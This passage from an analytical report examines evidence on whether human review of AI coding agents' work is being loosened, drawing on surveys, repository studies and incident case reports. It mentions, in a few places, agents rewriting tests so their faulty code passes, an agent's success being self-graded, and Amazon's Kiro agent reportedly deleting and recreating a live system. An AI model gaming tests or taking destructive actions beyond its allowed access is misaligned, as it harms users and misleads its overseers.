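Public projects also differ from companies. Open-source maintainers get many submissions from strangers, and they can reject an unwanted change or let it wait for weeks. A company's developers usually know who submitted a change, and somebody is often waiting for it. Wider review in public projects therefore doesn't mean that review has become more common inside companies.

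### Earned trust and habituation

People with well-founded trust in an agent check it less where it has done well, but they still look closely at risky work and become stricter if the agent gets worse. Habituated people check less everywhere and may not notice that the agent has changed.

The records contain some signs of the first pattern. In Agarwal's data, projects merged 69 percent of agents' changes to tests without human review, but only 25 percent of their bug fixes. The rates for human-written changes varied much less, from 8 to 14 percent. The projects seem to have chosen which agent changes to read, though not always wisely, because an agent can rewrite a test to make its own faulty code pass. Willison reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team similarly still reviews critical changes by hand but relies increasingly on automated review for less central parts of the product.

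Anthropic's staff also had some reason to intervene less. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so the result is weaker than an independently checked one.

Earned trust and habituation can also occur together. Suppose an agent's changes used to contain two faults per thousand, and a reviewer caught one and missed the other. If the agent improves to one fault per thousand and the reviewer stays as attentive, an average of 0.5 faults per thousand will get through. But if finding fewer faults makes the reviewer less attentive and the detection rate falls from 50 to 25 percent, the average will be 0.75. The code is still safer than before, and the reviewer was right to expect fewer faults, but reduced attention has cancelled half of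 the improvement.

To distinguish habituation from trust based on an agent's performance, researchers would need to know how many faults each reviewer missed. Neither study of repeat reviewers tracked code changes after they were merged. Companies could count missed faults by linking later bugs to the people who approved the code, or by planting faults, which would also be necessary to test for drift. A new version of an agent that performs worse on some tasks would provide a natural experiment. Reviewers whose trust depends on performance should soon start rejecting more of its work on those tasks, while habituated reviewers would approve about as much as before.

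### Why the records do not isolate competition

None of these records shows what competitors were doing, whether a manager had demanded more speed, or whether developers thought their colleagues were skipping checks. Each trend also has an explanation that doesn't involve competition. Prompts are tedious, agents have improved, and tool makers have changed the defaults.

Open-source projects accepted a large share of agents' changes without review in 2025, even though many of these projects have no sales to lose. Companies run some of them, but their records suggest that checks can loosen with little commercial pressure. Checking later recovered, so a period of weak checking does not have to lead to a steady decline.

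Competition between tool makers is easier to see, but it does not always favour looser oversight. When Anthropic announced the new default, it competed on both speed and safety, advertising faster work and publishing a comparison in which attacks on OpenAI's Codex succeeded more often than attacks on Claude Code. It attributed the change to its users' behaviour and its own tests, not to a rival's settings. At Bashi AI, commercial pressure favoured more checking, as the company tightened its merge rule while preparing to satisfy prospective clients. This gave it a complete set of approvals, but for more than a quarter of them nobody could say whether a person had made the decision.

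Researchers could test this directly by following companies before and after a close competitor released an important product. They could compare these companies' rates of unreviewed merges and bypassed prompts with those of similar companies in other markets over the same weeks. If the rates rose only among the competitor's rivals, and the agents and default settings were the same everywhere, competition would be the most likely cause. Tool makers and engineering-analytics firms already have much of the necessary data.

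## Surveys and audits: whether security review is skipped

Usage records cover code review in general and don't show whether a change also got a security review. Most of the evidence on security review comes from surveys, and companies that sell security or code-checking tools paid for nearly all of them. These sponsors benefit from alarming answers and choose which questions to ask.

The surveys also tend to fail to distinguish between four events. Suppose the online shop's agent rewrites the checkout page. The shop might release the page with no security review. It might release the page on Monday and have a specialist review it on Thursday, which exposes customers to any flaw for three days but may still catch the flaw before an attacker does. It might review the page in time, find a weakness and release the page anyway, which can be sensible if the weakness is minor. Or it might leave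 the whole review to a scanner or an AI model.

### Known weaknesses

Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) reports the largest recent survey. Checkmarx, which sells tools that find flaws in software, had the research firm Censuswide question 2,350 chief information security officers (CISOs), application security managers and developers in 14 countries in March 2026. Of these, 75 percent said their organizations knowingly deploy vulnerable code. *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI*, a trade-press account, adds that they do so "often or sometimes", so the figure combines companies that do it with every release and companies that do it a few times a year.

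A company can knowingly ship a weakness only if some check has already found it, so these answers are weak evidence about skipped reviews. A company that never scanned its code could honestly answer no. Better scanning would raise the figure even if nobody became more careless, and 70 percent of the respondents said they were finding more vulnerabilities. Only 9 percent of organizations fix more than 90 percent of their vulnerabilities within 90 days, so most of them ship known flaws because they have a backlog.

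In the Checkmarx survey, 47 percent of companies where AI wrote 81 to 100 percent of the production code ship software with known vulnerabilities, compared with 14 percent of companies where AI wrote 1 to 20 percent. Both figures are far below the overall 75 percent, so they probably count only people who answered "often". Companies that have AI write nearly all their code may also be younger or more hurried than the rest, which could explain some of the gap, and the survey cannot separate these factors from the effect of AI.

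### Missing and late tests

A survey by Black Duck, another security vendor, comes closer to measuring missing reviews. Of the more than 1,000 software and security professionals surveyed in July and August 2025, nearly 60 percent said they deploy code daily or more often (Black Duck, 2025). According to TechNadu's *Too Fast, Too Vulnerable*, about 62 percent of organizations in the survey security-test less than 60 percent of their applications. Some of the untested applications may be minor internal tools. Because the survey counts applications rather than changes, it also doesn't show how often organizations release untested updates to applications they have tested.

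Other surveys combine very different behaviours. *State of AI in Pentesting*, a report on tests in which hired experts try to break into a system, found that 64 percent of organizations said testing timelines either delay their releases or force them to ship with known risks. That figure counts companies that accept a delay to protect their customers together with companies that may put customers at risk to avoid one. The report also found that 76 percent deploy significant changes at least weekly, but only 21 percent validate security on every release. The rest may test monthly, in which case many of their reviews would be late rather than skipped.

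Aikido's *State of AI Security Development 2026* (2026) has a similar problem. Two-thirds of respondents said that false alarms from security tools had led them to bypass security, dismiss findings or delay fixes. That figure may include reviewers who dismissed findings after concluding they were false, as reviewers should.

### Who checks AI-written code

Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025. Its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) says that 48 percent completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it". Another 27 percent somewhat agreed, which presumably means that they usually check, and only 14 percent disagreed. Sonar summarizes this result as "only 48% always verify" AI-written code before committing it. Asked how AI had changed their approach to code security, 37 percent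 said their reviews had become more rigorous and about 7 percent said less rigorous. People tend to overstate their own diligence on such questions, but these answers don't suggest that half of developers commit AI code without reading it.

A year later, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. As Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47 percent said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. Only 14 percent said they had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

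Eighty-two percent said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so the 47 percent figure doesn't necessarily mean that machines are replacing people. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29 percent of them have both kinds of review. The quality of the human review is a bigger worry. Asked how well they understand the code, 58 percent said they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Code can pass its tests and still have a security hole like the shop's forgeable discount codes. Only 22 percent said their organizations track how many defects reach customers, so most have little way of knowing whether their reviews work.

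Developers seem fairly comfortable with machine review as long as a person gives final approval. In a March 2026 survey of 831 engineers for Black Duck's *The State of AI-Powered Software Development*, 30 percent thought the model that wrote the code should also check it for security flaws, and 56 percent preferred a separate AI agent. But 84 percent wanted a person to approve what a security agent suggested. About half named security testing as a bottleneck, which suggests that many teams still do it.

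In the same survey, 48 percent of top executives rated the quality of AI-generated code as excellent, compared with 8 percent of technical contributors. A survey that pools executives with developers, as Checkmarx's does, can therefore produce a different result by recruiting more of one group.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academics with no apparent commercial sponsor, questioned 239 people from 31 countries who had experience of code review. Respondents said they would put effort into reviewing an AI-written change if it had a limited scope, evidence beyond automated tests and a person who would take responsibility for it afterwards. Without those, they were more likely to postpone or reject it. The survey describes how reviewers allocate their time, but it doesn't measure how often they skip reviews.

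### The rate before agents

The rate of skipping security steps was already high before agents, so a high rate today would not show that agents had changed anything. In 2021, Invicti, a company that sells security scanners, surveyed 600 executives, developers and security staff. Help Net Security's *Organizations making security trade-offs in the push to innovate* reports that 70 percent "frequently" or "always" completed projects without carrying out all the security steps. Invicti's *7 reasons why development teams skip security steps* (2023) presents a 2022 result of 74 percent as confirmation, although the 2022 question was about releasing software with unaddressed vulnerabilities, not skipping steps. Checkmarx's series starts with *91% of Companies Knowingly Release Vulnerable Applications* (2024), based on over 1,500 respondents.

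| Survey | Respondents who said their organization did this |
|---|---|
| Invicti, 2021 | 70% frequently or always completed projects without all security steps |
| Invicti, 2022 | 74% frequently or routinely released software with unaddressed vulnerabilities |
| Checkmarx, 2024 | 91% knowingly released vulnerable applications |
| Checkmarx, 2025 | 81% knowingly shipped vulnerable code |
| Checkmarx, 2026 | 75% knowingly deployed vulnerable code often or sometimes |

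Checkmarx's figure fell by 16 percentage points over two years in which AI came to write a large share of the code. A race toward weaker security would be expected to raise the figure, so the fall is evidence against one, but weak evidence. The sample grew, and its mix of countries and jobs may have changed. Autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so only the 2026 survey clearly covers the period after that. The figure also combines "often" and "sometimes" answers, so it could fall even if the share answering "often" rose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Majority of Organizations Ship Vulnerable Code, Study Finds* (2025) gives the "often" share only for Europe, where it was 32 percent.

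Complaints that security slows people down are not new. Security Boulevard's *Secure Design Is Still Not The Norm* (2021) reports that 80 percent of Invicti's respondents thought security processes delayed delivery at least somewhat. In Black Duck's 2025 survey, 81 percent said security testing slowed development.

None of these surveys counts individual changes, so exposure could grow while the percentage stays steady. A company that used to ship ten known weaknesses a year and now ships thirty would give the same answer both years.

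### How projects handle security-related changes

Public code repositories provide evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched for security terms in the collection of 2025 pull requests that Duma and Yu and their colleagues also used. After checking the matches by hand, they had 1,293 security-related changes written by agents. Of those that had been closed, 61.5 percent were merged, compared with 77.3 percent of agents' other changes. The security-related changes took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for the rest, and received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0.

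Siddiq and colleagues attribute part of this difference in merge rates to extra caution about security, but most of it seems to come from size, because the security-related changes touched about twice as many files. The researchers found no significant difference among changes with short or medium-length descriptions. Among those with long descriptions, projects merged 53.4 percent of security-related changes and 60.2 percent of others. If the other changes had had the same mix of description lengths as the security-related ones, projects would have merged about 66 percent of them, which shrinks the gap from nearly 16 percentage points to under 5. People's own security-related changes in the same projects showed a gap of 4.3 points, not adjusted for size. Reviewers were probably somewhat stricter about security, but perhaps no more so for agents than for people.

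Some decisions were also much faster than average. Half of the security-related changes by OpenAI's Codex closed within about four minutes, and projects merged 86.6 percent of them. They tended to have short descriptions, and a developer may have read the code before opening the pull request. Still, four minutes leaves almost no time for a separate security review.

This closer attention does not seem to screen out security flaws. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) applied stricter criteria to the same collection and kept 675 changes. They ran the security scanner Semgrep on each project before and after the change and found that 104 of the changes (15.4 percent) added at least one new warning. Their breakdown by agent implies that 51 of the 354 merged changes (14 percent) and 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13 percent) added a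 warning. If reviewers had been screening out these weaknesses, the share should have been clearly lower among the merged changes.

A scanner's warning is not a confirmed flaw, and over a third of the warnings concerned search patterns that could run very slowly, which a small project might reasonably ignore. The records also don't show whether reviewers missed the weaknesses, accepted them or never looked. But the result is still a good reason to run a scanner before a merge, since an automated tool raised all of these warnings.

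### Whether agents write less secure code

Less security review might be justified if agents wrote safer code than people, and on two kinds of flaw they seem to. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found hardcoded credentials (passwords or keys written directly into the code) in 0.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.2 percent of people's. Code that could let an attacker run commands through two risky functions appeared in 0.2 percent of agents' pull requests and 0.8 percent of people's.

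A lower rate per change does not necessarily mean fewer flaws in total. Demirer and colleagues found that developers with AI tools opened about 2.5 times as many pull requests. At that volume, a team whose agents wrote everything would produce about as many changes with hardcoded credentials as before. The two rates also cover flaws that scanners find easily. They do not measure how often agents make mistakes that are harder to detect automatically, such as showing a customer's order to someone who should not see it.

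Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, tried to measure whether changes arrive with evidence that somebody had tested them. Across 1,454 matched pairs, agents' changes included such evidence more often than people's, contrary to the preregistered prediction. But the AI-assisted measure agreed with human judgments only 4 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the type of evidence, below the 80 percent that Dautovi and Wu had required. The two human judges also hardly agreed with each other, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

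### Required and performed reviews

The best way to find skipped reviews is to compare the reviews a company requires with those it performed. Manji's audit of Bashi AI did this for general code review, but not for security review. In the startup's first ten weeks, when administrators could still merge without a second person's approval, 264 of 391 merges had none. Over the next five days, when the team was supposed to follow the approval rule, 18 of 59 merges violated either that rule or the test requirement. Fourteen of the 18 got approval after the merge, and four never got it.

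Manji also found a failure that the surveys did not cover. On 1 October, a merge script misread the test results and recorded four changes as having passed. Three had failed the required test, and the test had not started for the fourth. A manager surveyed that week could still have correctly said that the company's rule required an approval and a passing test for every change.

Such rules are often weaker than they appear. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) examined tool makers' documentation for mechanisms that force a person to take responsibility for an agent's work. It found 15, and companies can switch off or get around 13 of them. For instance, when a rule about who may commit code blocks GitHub's own agent, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the list of accounts that may bypass the rule.

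### The reasons people give

In Checkmarx's 2026 survey, respondents mainly said they shipped vulnerable code because they believed existing controls would limit the risk, hoped nobody would discover the flaw (30 percent) or had a business, feature or security deadline to meet (27 percent). The answers in 2024 were similar. Business Wire reports that 29 percent of application security managers cited a deadline, 18 percent of CISOs hoped nobody could exploit the flaw, and 29 percent of developers said a later release would fix it.

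Competitors don't appear in any of the published reasons. Competition may still play a part, because people who pick from a list can't choose a reason that isn't on it, and a deadline may exist because a rival is about to launch something. A deadline may equally come from a customer's contract, a trade show or a manager's annual goals. Invicti blamed "innovation pressures" in 2021 but did not ask who was applying them.

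Checkmarx's headline claim about pressure is also uncertain because two accounts of it differ. Its press release says 95 percent of CISOs feel pressure to "suppress or delay" compliance-related security issues when deadlines are at stake. The trade-press account describes pressure on respondents in general to "prioritize or delay reporting" of such an issue, and pressure to prioritize a security problem could be good. Even if the press release's wording is accurate, 48 of the 95 percentage points come from people who felt the pressure only occasionally, and feeling pressure does not mean they gave in to it.

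## Case reports: safety margins in software operations

Surveys record what people say their companies usually do, but after a serious failure, investigators can read logs and messages, question staff, and establish which check was missing and sometimes why. US government bodies did this for failures at Knight Capital, Uber and Microsoft, and CrowdStrike published an analysis of its own failure. Amazon, the fifth company covered here, was the only one using AI coding agents, and the public evidence on its outages is mainly leaked documents and the company's denials.

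### Knight Capital: no second look

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange opened a new program for small investors' orders. To let its customers take part, Knight had added code to its order router, which split their orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated Knight's trading that morning, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces a loss of more than $460 million to one copying mistake.

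Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that had once switched this function on, so they activated it on that server. The function had originally stopped sending orders once a customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the part that kept count in 2005 without retesting the rest, so the function kept sending them. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

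A second technician could have found the mistake by comparing the eight servers, but Knight had no written procedure requiring this check. Other groups at the company had written procedures. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails with an error message naming the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the emergency, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too.

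Knight bore most of the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the company nearly went bankrupt. Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have, because the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 percent while Knight's trades made up most of the volume.

If a second check of the installation cost $1,000 and was certain to find the missing code, it would have paid for itself even if only one installation in 460,000 went this badly wrong. Knight could not pass the loss on to anyone, so it did not go without the check because others would bear the harm. More likely, nobody had imagined a loss that large. The SEC found that Knight's risk reviews had not considered whether the router might malfunction. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test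 data, and it had fixed that problem without examining which other systems could send mistaken orders.

Pressure for speed is only an inference in this case. The SEC had approved the exchange's program on 3 July, less than a month before the program opened, so the team may have been in a hurry. But the SEC did not find that anyone skipped a check to save time, or that Knight had ever required a second technician for the router. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to pay an outside consultant to review its software development and installation, its controls on trading risk and its response to incidents.

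### Uber: one operator where there had been two

Uber's self-driving tests are the closest precedent for reducing human supervision of an automated system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign liability, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

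The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions with each switch, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

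Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each self-driving test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other logged unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the logging enough for one person to do both jobs, and that the change let it run more test cars. The same staff could now run up to twice as many. Many other companies were developing self-driving cars, so competition may have contributed, but Uber did not give it as a reason.

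Nobody can be sure that a second operator would have saved Herzberg, since that person's main job was logging. The NTSB argued that a second operator might have spotted the danger and would have reminded the first to do the job. Having a colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder for the first operator to watch a television show.

The operator who remained had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB regarded looking away for long periods as a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

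Uber had also replaced one automated check with a weaker one. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with a system that warned of collisions and braked for pedestrians. Uber switched that system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise between conflicting commands. Uber's software waited a second before braking in an emergency, in case the alarm was false, and it would not brake hard if it could no longer avoid the crash. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research organisation, Thatcham, got similar results with a real car and a crash dummy.

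These decisions were more dangerous together than separately. Uber's engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies, while its managers halved the number of people in the car and its supervisors seldom checked whether the remaining operator was watching the road. Uber had no safety manager whose job was to assess the combined risk. Arizona provided little oversight. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state's committee on self-driving cars met only twice.

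The failure killed Herzberg, who had no part in the tests. Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe operation. When it resumed in December 2018, it put two people in each car and installed cameras that sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's braking system on. Uber had resolved the technical conflict that had justified switching it off by changing the frequency of its own radars and working out with Volvo which braking command should take priority. Testing was far slower, though, as Uber now drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

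### Microsoft: a safeguard stopped to prevent outages

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private experts, concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the attack was preventable.

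The hackers had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft uses to mark a login as genuine. Companies replace such keys regularly so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It had automated key replacement for business accounts but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys altogether. It had no system to alert staff that an active key was getting old, and the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

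Microsoft's decision to stop replacing a key shows how a company can lose a safeguard without trying to go faster, although replacing a key is not a review of anyone's work. The documented reason was availability. Customers notice an outage immediately and complain, while an old key causes no trouble until somebody steals it.

A second weakness had more to do with product demand. Customers had asked for a single service that listed the keys for both consumer and business accounts. Microsoft provided one but did not adequately update the software that had to tell the two kinds of key apart, so a consumer key could open business email.

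The Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a corporate culture at Microsoft that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It also advised the company to consider holding back new features until security had substantially improved. That advice implies features were competing with security for staff and money, which is plausible but goes beyond the evidence about the key.

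The Board also interviewed other large cloud providers and found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, had reworked its login system after an attack in 2009 and automated key replacement where it could. Microsoft's rivals had stronger protection and were still able to compete, so Microsoft was not matching lower standards elsewhere in the market.

It is less certain that regular key replacement would have stopped the hackers. The 2016 key would no longer have worked, but Microsoft never found out how the hackers got it, so they might have stolen a newer one the same way. They would at least have had to repeat the theft, and risk being caught, each time Microsoft changed the key.

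Microsoft's customers bore most of the harm, and one of them, the State Department, had to discover the attack itself. It did so using a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. British victims had no such logs, so their government had more trouble verifying what Microsoft told it. In effect, Microsoft was charging customers extra for a way to check on its service, and the Board called for an end to the practice.

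Microsoft cancelled the stolen key, used the safer business system to replace other keys, and improved its monitoring. In November 2023 it announced a company-wide security program. Two months later it disclosed that different hackers, whom the US government links to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. The Board took this as a sign that Microsoft had not yet made the necessary changes.

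### CrowdStrike: an update without stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside its customers' computers, where a fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed millions of Windows devices around the world (The Hacker News, 2024). CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update was a small file of detection rules rather than a new version of the program, and that the company sends out such files to counter new threats "at operational speed".

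The immediate cause was a mismatch between the format for these rules, which had 21 fields, and the program on customers' computers, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program had never read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows.

CrowdStrike had an automated validator that examined each file before release. But the validator and the files were both built on the mistaken assumption that the program would supply 21 values, so the validator couldn't catch the error. Running each new rule in the program itself before release would have tested the assumption, but CrowdStrike did not do this. An AI model that reviews code written by a similar model could miss errors for the same reason.

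In an earlier account of the failure, CrowdStrike (2024) said it released the file because it had tested the rule format in March, it trusted the validator, and previous releases, including three sets of rules in April, had caused no trouble. But those releases provided no evidence about the fault, because none of them used the 21st field. More releases like them would have made staff more confident without making the next release any safer.

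The missing check was a staged release. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of computers and waited, it could have stopped after crashing about 1 percent as many machines. The pressure for speed is documented, since these updates were partly meant to be fast, but it was not simply commercial. Customers pay CrowdStrike to respond before attackers reach them, and a staged release leaves most of them without the new protection for longer. In its analysis, the company does not mention competitors or a decision to drop staging. Microsoft certified new versions of CrowdStrike's program after extensive tests, but CrowdStrike could change the rule files afterwards because they counted as configuration, not code. Osmani suggests giving configuration changes only an automatic check and a quick look, which would have been badly wrong in this case.

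Customers suffered most of the disruption. CrowdStrike gave no figure for the damage, but reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July. It changed its system to test each new rule and then release it in stages to larger groups of computers, with a wait between stages. It also gave customers more control over when they received updates. The company corrected the program and the validator, and hired two outside firms to review its code. Most of these checks were new, rather than earlier checks that had been restored.

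### Amazon: the Kiro interruption

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon also sells, fix a problem in a live system. Kiro's solution caused a 13-hour outage, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes reporting by the Financial Times. The agent reportedly had the permissions of a human operator and did not need a second person's approval. A senior employee told the Financial Times that AI tools had caused two recent outages, which the employee called "small but entirely foreseeable", as quoted by The Stack.

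Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It did not affect computing, storage, databases or AI services, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". It said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems, because it tries to learn from every incident, not because the impact was large. Gizmodo reported that Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence.

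Both accounts describe someone with too much access and a review that became mandatory only after the incident. They differ on whether it mattered that an agent was using that access. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the system, but a person might have hesitated first. Amazon could settle the question by comparing how often agents and people with the same permissions cause such incidents. Amazon has a commercial reason to defend Kiro, while the employees who spoke to the newspaper were anonymous and may have seen only part of what happened.

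Pressure to use the tool is better documented than pressure to skip checks. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers wanted 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked how many did. Amazon also steered staff toward Kiro and away from rival products, according to Gizmodo. A usage target can overload reviewers even if nobody is told to stop reviewing, but nobody has shown that this happened at AWS. The same Engadget report mentions a much more serious 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier, which Amazon traced to a bug in ordinary automation software.

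### Amazon: the retail outages and the sign-off rule

Amazon's retail site had larger problems in March 2026. On 2 March it showed customers the wrong delivery times. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* cites an internal review that found nearly 120,000 lost orders and about 1.6 million website errors, and listed Amazon's AI tool Q as one of the main contributors. Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* describes four severe incidents in one week, including six hours when shoppers could not check out or see prices. Amazon lost sales, and the problems presumably also harmed shoppers and the independent merchants who use the site.

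The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" involving, among other things, "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed new uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established" as one contributing factor. Fortune (2026) reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon also began a 90-day "code safety reset" of about 335 critical systems, which Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes as deliberately adding friction to code changes.

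Amazon disputed much of this as well. According to a second article, Fortune (2026), the company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the meeting about the outages as a routine weekly review, not an emergency one. It denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and said that AWS was not involved in any of the incidents.

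Some of the contradictions may come from wording. An engineer who acts on an agent's advice has made an AI-assisted change even if the agent wrote no code. A stricter approval rule for everyone who changes a critical system would not be specific to engineers who use AI tools. A short summary of Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* mentions additional approvals without limiting them to AI-assisted work. But a single incident involving AI tools is hard to reconcile with a trend. The briefing note may have been an early draft that Amazon later corrected, or Amazon may be using a narrow definition of involvement.

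The same summary lists "bypassed authorization requirements" among the causes of the outages. That would be the most direct evidence of skipped checks, but the summary doesn't identify who bypassed them or why. If the sign-off rule existed as reported, it resembles the one a junior engineer described to Chen and Stratton, which was also introduced after outages.

### Pressure, drift and ordinary error

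The next table sets out the check at issue in each case and the reasons for its absence that the companies or investigators documented.

| Case | State of the check | Documented reason | Who bore most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Second technician never required | None | Knight |
| Uber | Second operator removed | More test cars | A pedestrian |
| Microsoft | Key replacement stopped | Preventing outages | Customers |
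| CrowdStrike | No staged release for rule files | None, though the files were meant to go out fast | Customers |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Peer review not mandatory | None | Few people, by Amazon's account |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | Amazon, shoppers and probably merchants |

Only Uber is on record as having reduced supervision to get more done, and no company is on record as having done so because of a rival. The lack of such a record is weak evidence that competition played no part, because the SEC was looking for broken rules and the NTSB for the causes of a crash, and neither had much reason to ask what competitors were doing. The Cyber Safety Review Board did look at competitors, and its findings are evidence against a race among cloud providers.

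The Microsoft case fits Rasmussen's account of drift best. Each step had a sensible local reason, and the danger built up quietly while other defences hid it. The Board wrote that Microsoft had "drifted away" from a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features. But the Board compared that email with the company's conduct two decades later and did not measure what happened in between, so its comparison is better evidence of a gap than of a gradual decline.

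Uber is a mixed case. It moved to one operator through a single deliberate decision rather than gradually. But that decision combined with weaker braking and unwatched recordings, which is closer to Rasmussen's ferry example, in which people made separate decisions without seeing their joint effect.

The Knight and CrowdStrike failures look more like ordinary errors in systems that lacked a layer of protection. At Knight, a technician missed a server, and at CrowdStrike, engineers miscounted a list of fields. Neither company is known to have had the missing check and then dropped it, so it's hard to say that a safety margin shrank. Staff behavior may have drifted, since CrowdStrike's staff relied partly on past successes and Knight's weren't reading a stream of automated emails that they may have read earlier. At AWS, engineers probably gave a new tool old permissions before anyone had written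 rules for it, which would be a failure to extend oversight rather than a loosening of it.

### The failures that did not happen

All of these companies lacked a check and then had a failure, but that pattern alone does not show that the missing checks mattered. If 95 percent of companies lack a useless check, five failures chosen at random will all come from companies without it 77 percent of the time. The real cases are even less informative as a group, since they became standard examples partly because people had identified a missing safeguard. Better evidence comes from analysis of individual cases, such as the Volvo simulations, which estimated what would have happened with the check in place.

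Failures also can't show how often companies can drop a check without a disaster. If 10,000 companies installed software without a second check, and one in 2,000 had a disaster each year, investigators would write five reports and nobody would hear about the other 9,995 companies. If each disaster cost as much as Knight's, the average loss would be $230,000 per company a year, and a second check that prevented all of them would be worth up to that much to each company. If each disaster cost $1 million, the check would be worth at most $500 a year, and most of the companies would be right to do without it. The five reports would read much the same in both cases.

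The same selection leaves out companies that noticed a weakness and fixed it in time, because there would have been no failure to investigate. Knight, Uber, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and AWS all added or restored safeguards after something went wrong, so these cases could give the impression that companies tighten checks only after a failure.

Companies could fill in much of the missing information from their own records. A broker could compare all its servers every month and count how many held the wrong code without causing trouble. CrowdStrike presumably knows how many rule files it released without a staged rollout before one caused a crash. Uber had cameras facing its operators before and after it removed the second person. Before anyone was hurt, it could have reviewed a random sample of those recordings to see whether operators looked away more when they were alone.

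## Case reports: frontier AI laboratories

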